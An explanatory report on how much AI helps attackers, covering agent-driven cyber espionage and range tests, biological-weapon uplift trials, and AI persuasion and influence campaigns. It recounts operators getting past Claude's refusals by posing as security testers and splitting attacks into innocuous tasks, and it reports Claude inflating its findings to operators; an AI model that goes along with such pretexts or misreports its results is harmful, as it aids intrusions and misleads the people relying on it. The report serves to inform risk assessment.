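An attack on a computer network usually follows the same few stages. The attacker chooses a target and looks for a weakness, which might be a programming error, an old machine that nobody updates or an employee who will type a password into a fake website. The attacker uses the weakness to get in. The first computer rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker spreads through the network, often by trying passwords found on one machine on all the others. Then the attacker copies data, locks it for ransom or breaks something.

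A large hacking operation used to need a team of skilled people. AI agents can now do most of the work between choosing the target and taking the data, but in the best-documented cases people still choose the target and decide what to do with the results.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude, its AI model, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

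The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands as an agent. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so they told it that they worked for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The work was divided like this:

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
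|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Named the organisation and started the work |
| Finding a weakness | Mapped the target's systems, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them | Waited for Claude's report |
| Getting in | Carried out the break-in | Read the report and approved the break-in |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Reviewed the passwords and approved their use on sensitive systems |
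| Taking data | Copied the data and sorted it by its value to a spy | Decided what to take away |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the campaign, which it calls the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading and approving. But the percentage measures effort, and those few minutes of human work included the decision to attack that organisation at all. People chose the harmful goal and approved the main steps.

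Only "a handful" of the 30 or so attacks succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic doesn't explain why it blames China, name any victims or say exactly how many attacks succeeded. It also doesn't publish the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would help other security teams look for the same group. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. The report also can't show how much AI helped the group, because a well-funded team of spies might have broken into a handful of those organisations without it.

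### Spies, criminals and students

The cases Anthropic has disclosed since then involve a much wider range of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and it does publish technical traces for several of them.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government or the drone industry. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but rewriting malware this way could make each new detection much less useful.

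Criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another group, based in China and including two undergraduates, had agents search for unknown flaws in security equipment even while its members were away. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

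The clearest example of uplift is a French speaker who, working alone, attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got into at least 14. The attacker then built a search engine where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. The attacker used stolen keys throughout the campaign to access AI models that other people were paying for.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how common such attacks are. A larger set of 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make attack tools such as malware. This set isn't a random sample either, because it includes only accounts on which Anthropic had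 enough detail, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026).

In the 2026 cases, some jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran on a schedule with nobody watching. People still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

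On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free, open-source tool that uses a language model to automate break-ins. An AI company can ban an account, but nobody can recall the copies of ARTEX that attackers already have. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI, quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*, says that people "with minimal technical expertise" can use ARTEX to attack many targets at once. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

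### What the British tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what models can do to a network without human help. It builds cyber ranges, which are imitation company networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model averaged 16.

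By May a later version of the same model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI estimates the speed of progress from a separate set of smaller tasks. It gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert needs for it, and then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every *d* months, then in a year it grows by a factor of

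2^(12/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that *d* was 8 months, which means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

The trend is less certain than these figures make it seem. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long they take people. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks are too easy to show how good it is.

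The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were also easier than many real networks. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending. In a well-run company, an intruder who tries one password after another sets off an alarm, and someone can lock the account or disconnect the machine. On AISI's ranges, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

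AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

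Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and invented techniques and built their own tools to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' protections. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems directly, though they still had no passwords. The network ran automated security software, but no security team was watching it.

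That last omission matters because 15 hours gives a security team time to notice something. In an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra got better at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly any better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on evasion compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test described in Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, an automated defender that changed the network's rules during an attack cut the attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. Alias Robotics promotes its own defence software, so its figures need independent confirmation.

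Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doesn't think the Zero Energy result shows that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation had no defenders, but that is little reassurance to an organisation with old software and nobody on duty at night.

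### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model qualifies if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in a range of well-protected systems and write working attacks for them without help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

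The level describes what a model can do with suitable tools and access. It doesn't mean that anyone has used the model this way, or that the public version will help with such attacks. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is one reason OpenAI also limits who can use the model's full abilities.

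People can reasonably disagree about how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened". Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Zero Energy was hardened in most respects, but the setup error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fail against the best-defended networks.

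### Finding flaws and fixing them

The skills that help a model break into a network also help the network's owner find its flaws before an attacker does. AISI used several frontier models for two weeks to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. It found several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and its staff fixed them. Defenders have some advantages because they know how their systems work and can disconnect a machine when something looks wrong, while an intruder has to work out the network from inside without being noticed.

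But after a model finds a flaw, the software company has to write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else, and then every customer has to install it. Once the repair is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. Anthropic describes criminals who race to attack organisations that haven't installed the repair yet. If AI finds many more flaws and repairs take as long as before, the number of known, unrepaired flaws will grow.

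The NCSC now tells organisations to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair. But repairs can interrupt services. After an attack on its systems, the Canadian government warned that it might have to take web services offline while it installed repairs, according to Slashdot's *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026).

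Defenders also have limited time to prepare. Developers currently run the most capable models on their own computers, so they can refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without those safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and has since found a smaller gap. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

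For the next year or two, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least where defenders are slow to fix flaws. After that it's harder to say, because software that AI has searched thoroughly should have fewer flaws left to find.

### How bad could it get?

The most likely damage is more of the theft, extortion and broken services that have already happened. An attack on the European Commission in October 2026 led to a shutdown of more than ten days, according to Human Events. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. In Canada, hackers apparently used AI tools to get into a system that issues export permits for products including nuclear reactors, according to The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). None of these brief accounts explains how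 much the AI contributed. An "AI-assisted" attack could be one that agents carried out almost alone or one in which a chatbot improved the wording of an email.

Attacks on hospitals or utilities could also kill people. A hospital that can't read its records may have to delay treatment, and a long power cut endangers anyone who depends on medical equipment at home. Anthropic's recent cases mainly involve stolen data, but one criminal group claimed it could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. The Cooling Tower result adds to the concern, because an attacker has to reach the industrial controls of a power station or water plant to damage it.

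It is much harder to see how a network attack alone could kill everyone. Such an attack can only hurt people through something a computer controls, and people can often disconnect that computer, run the equipment by hand or rebuild it. Networks also differ, so an attack that works on one electricity company may fail on another. Attackers usually have a reason to limit the damage too, since an extortionist needs victims who can pay and a spy wants the target to keep working.

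The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* includes disruption of food, energy and communications networks among the ways that experts think AI could cause a global catastrophe. If the disruption lasted long enough, hunger and disease could kill far more people than the attack itself. But some people would survive almost any collapse of this kind, particularly those who already grow their own food. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would therefore need the network attack to give them access to something deadlier, such as a weapon. The same article reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, but that is a fear about loss of control rather than misuse.

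## How much does AI help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon has to make a physical thing, and AI can do much less of that work than it can of hacking. Hackers who have a program that breaks into one network can copy it and try it on the next.

Broadly, making and using a biological or chemical weapon takes six stages: having the idea, gathering the knowledge, obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work, producing enough of the weapon to do harm, and releasing it. Written knowledge covers the first two stages fairly well, and a chatbot can give advice about the rest. But the person still has to obtain the materials, and a written procedure can't give a beginner steady hands or the ability to notice when something looks wrong. Biologists call such skills tacit knowledge, meaning that people learn them through practice and find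 them hard to write down.

To measure uplift, researchers usually give two groups the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If 20% of the AI group succeed and 10% of the other group do, the uplift is a factor of 2. A factor of 1 means AI made no difference. The internet-only group is essential because a chatbot's answer can look alarming even when a search engine would find everything in it.

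Early studies of this kind found little benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one in which RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some of them with AI models from the summer of 2023. The plans made with AI were not significantly more workable than those made without it. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and also found no significant effect. Those models are now very old, and neither study included laboratory work.

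### Beginners in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models outscored biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without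 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) were the core steps. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

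In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence. In the internet group, 5 of 76 (6.6%) did. The uplift was therefore

5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79.

AI users did slightly worse, but with only nine successes in all, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

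Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have slightly hindered novices, but it more probably helped them modestly, and it is unlikely to have tripled their chance of success. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

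The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

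A real attacker would also face obstacles that the participants didn't. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and get help from other people, none of which the participants were allowed to do.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes the newest uplift trial, a small one from November 2026. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and Reflection scored the plans against a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, another company's AI model, so the trial measured what Beam added to existing AI, not what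 AI added to the internet. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

Even a much larger uplift might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that finding an uplift of 5 in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This may be because beginners are only some of the people who could cause one.

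### Why written tests give a different answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that someone could misuse.

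Participants in Zhang's and Hong's studies used models of about the same age, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI can't explain the gap between Zhang's result of 4.16 and Hong's of about 1.4. Zhang's figure measures accuracy on questions and Hong's measures success at practical tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference in the kind of work probably explains much of the gap.

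An expert who writes a test question has already done part of the work by choosing the relevant facts and the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and recognise a bad answer. Many people find this hard even at a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. In Hong's laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

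Someone with eight weeks and a search engine can eventually find much of the written knowledge, so AI might mainly help people reach the same point sooner. That would fit what happened with the cells.

So the 4.16 figure doesn't mean that four times as many beginners could make a weapon. But a trained biologist already has much of the practical skill that Hong's participants lacked, and might gain a good deal more from AI than they did.

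### Trained scientists and states

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect AI's help to depend on who uses it. A lone beginner mainly gets information and help with troubleshooting. People with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and experts gain speed and help with neighbouring fields. A state may gain the least in relative terms because it already has specialists, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could do more harm than a large improvement to a beginner's project.

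Anthropic's two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons also assume different people:

- A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

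Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as CB-1, although the company says it is hard to be fully confident. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it gives only vetted partners access to that version. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that block many biology requests or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic concedes that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected version, for example by stealing it.

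The strongest evidence for this concern comes from an exercise about protecting crops. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using AI and gave them 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, but two of the other three teams produced better plans than any of the teams with a plant disease specialist. Outside experts estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

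The result is striking, but only six teams took part. All of them had Mythos 5, and without an unaided group for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the specialists' usual advantage the model removed. The 72.5 days is an estimate, and no one grew a plant to test the plans.

In another exercise, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in obtaining materials and production. Every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. Chemists who tested the model found that it made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones. Its attack plans looked plausible on paper, but it couldn't solve the problems of making a weapon in quantity.

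Anthropic gives two main reasons for rating Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to continue with a plan after detecting a flaw in it. The company also couldn't test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would work. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and the company could benefit from making the model sound either safer or more powerful than it is.

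Anthropic's assessment has changed little with its later models. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, because it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept a similar model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. Anthropic sets these levels itself and can change them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new types of weapons.

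The few real cases that Anthropic has disclosed also involve trained scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five cases in which working scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm." In one case, a scientist preparing a grant application wanted to make a virus spread more easily. Such research can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic became more worried when it found signs that the work was for a military research body, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic banned the accounts.

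These cases can't prove that anyone was building a weapon. Intent is hard to judge from a conversation because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic thinks older models such as Claude Opus 4 couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer ones can handle far more complex work. If Anthropic is right, Hong and colleagues' trial used models from just before the change that matters most for trained scientists.

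### Do practical obstacles still stop most attempts?

Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks these warnings underestimate the physical work. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried, he said that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. Every piece has to go in at the right time and under the right conditions, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. He says developing drugs would be easy if a good design were enough. He also says that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police work control the supply of materials.

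The chemical example is strong because it shows that published knowledge alone hasn't led to widespread attacks. But chemical weapons may also be rare because few people want to use them. Supply controls are also harder to apply to biology because, as Chan and colleagues note, peaceful research often needs the same materials and equipment as weapons work.

Xing's opponents think that AI and other technology are weakening the obstacles themselves. They argue, among other things, that a model can coach a person through laboratory work. In the same CNN story, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that many people already ask AI systems exactly which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that calls the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated and reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live, dangerous virus. A beginner could still fail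 with accurate guidance. But more than half of Hong's internet group learned to grow cells without any AI, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Assembling DNA and producing the virus was much harder than they had expected, which supports Xing.

Specialised biological models may weaken another barrier. They learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text and can propose new ones. A survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI tools for biology. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. In chemistry, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of possible toxic molecules within hours.

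A list of molecules is far from a weapon, because someone still has to make a substance and test whether it behaves as the model predicted. In biology, a new sequence isn't necessarily dangerous, and a virus needs several properties besides novelty to cause an epidemic. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers showed that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked.

People can also pay others to do some of the physical work. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by post, and many laboratories now have machines that make it. Chan and colleagues consider DNA synthesis the critical point of control, because it turns a design on a computer into a real molecule. Buying DNA removes one difficult step for an attacker, but it also gives the company a chance to check the order. Robots can also do some of the handling. In three laboratory tests, a robot following instructions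 written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the two sides can look at the same evidence and disagree. An attack fails if any stage fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of gathering the right knowledge, 10% of obtaining the materials, 10% of getting the laboratory work right and 20% of managing production and release. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of success is

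0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If AI makes the knowledge perfect and changes nothing else, the chance only doubles, to 0.2%. This is essentially Xing's position. If AI and the services around it double the chance of success at every stage, the overall chance rises 16-fold, to 1.6%, even though no single improvement looks dramatic. Xing's opponents fear something like this.

In practice the gains may not multiply like this. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, but only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a beginner working alone, the evidence favours Xing, at least for the models of 2025. A trained team with its own laboratory starts with much better chances at the practical stages, so better advice could help it more. But nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI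 helps trained biologists.

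## Can people use AI to change what others believe?

Someone who wants to change what a population believes has to do three things: make convincing content, get people to see it, and change their minds or their behaviour once they have seen it. Propaganda might seem to be the kind of misuse that AI helps most, because it needs no laboratory and AI can produce words and pictures in any quantity, but making content is only the first of the three.

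AI has made persuasive content much cheaper to produce. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports an American ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh using a program called "fake_news_3.py" to have Claude write 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time. It also traced a larger network of about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to a French advertising agency.

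AI can also run fake accounts that post and comment to help content get seen. But people have no more time to read it, and rival propagandists can produce more content too, so attention is at least as scarce as before. To change minds, AI can hold a separate conversation with each person, which used to require a paid worker every time, but people still have to trust whoever they're talking to enough to keep listening.

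### Champion debaters against AI

The best evidence on changing minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

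The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

The table shows how far each group moved participants towards the assigned view, compared with the control group.

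| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the coaching tool | 9.7 |
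| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

Coaching seemed to help the debaters a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

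In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group.

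That makes the AI about three times as effective. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead of 14.7p is far too large to be chance. However, the canvassers had to type, and some of their skill probably depends on meeting people face to face.

### Why the AI won

The AI's average reply was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

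The AI gave people more reasons than a human could type in the time, and doesn't seem to have found a secret weakness in human psychology. The experiments can't show why giving more reasons works. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. A propagandist with a weak case can therefore use the same method as an honest campaigner.

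Getting people to act may require a different method. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. People who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more but weren't more likely to act. A 13-point shift in opinion is therefore weak evidence of how many people would vote differently.

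### What happens after the conversation

Most of the effect fades within months. The earlier paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up to the donation experiment after about four and a half months found no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

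It is impressive that one short conversation has any measurable effect months later. But a campaign would have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The participants were also unusually attentive, because they had volunteered for a survey that paid about £12 an hour, whereas most people can ignore a political message from a stranger. In an election, the other side would be arguing too, perhaps with the same AI. A friend or a doctor might also be more persuasive than the strangers the AI was compared with.

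Some features of the experiments are more realistic than they seem. Studies haven't found that telling people a message comes from an AI makes it less persuasive. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for.

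### What real campaigns have achieved

The campaigns that AI developers have uncovered look much less impressive. The developers rate how far each one spreads on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. But a campaign can spread widely without changing anyone's mind.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes nine influence campaigns, most of which attracted little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic rated a French agency's 70 news sites only Category Two, although the agency had more than 250 fake accounts to promote them. It gave its highest rating, Category Four, to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its material daily on a local radio station.

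OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. In one, the operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the accounts that ran it. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it wants to build data centres, but didn't claim that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to them.

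In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a much more successful campaign, in which Russian operators set up a fake think-tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, and OpenAI placed it in Category Five, higher than any campaign it had disrupted before.

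According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), local hires who did not know they were working for Russia wrote most of the think-tank's original content. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this campaign and an Iranian one, which reached Category Four, got their material into traditional media instead of only posting it online. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with real outlets. Both campaigns relied on people who already had an audience and some credibility.

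These reports probably make AI propaganda look weaker than it is. Developers sometimes ban the operators before a campaign can find an audience, and the most skilful operators may escape notice. OpenAI says that Chinese influence operations tend to run open-weight models on their own computers, where no American developer can monitor them.

### The American elections of 2026

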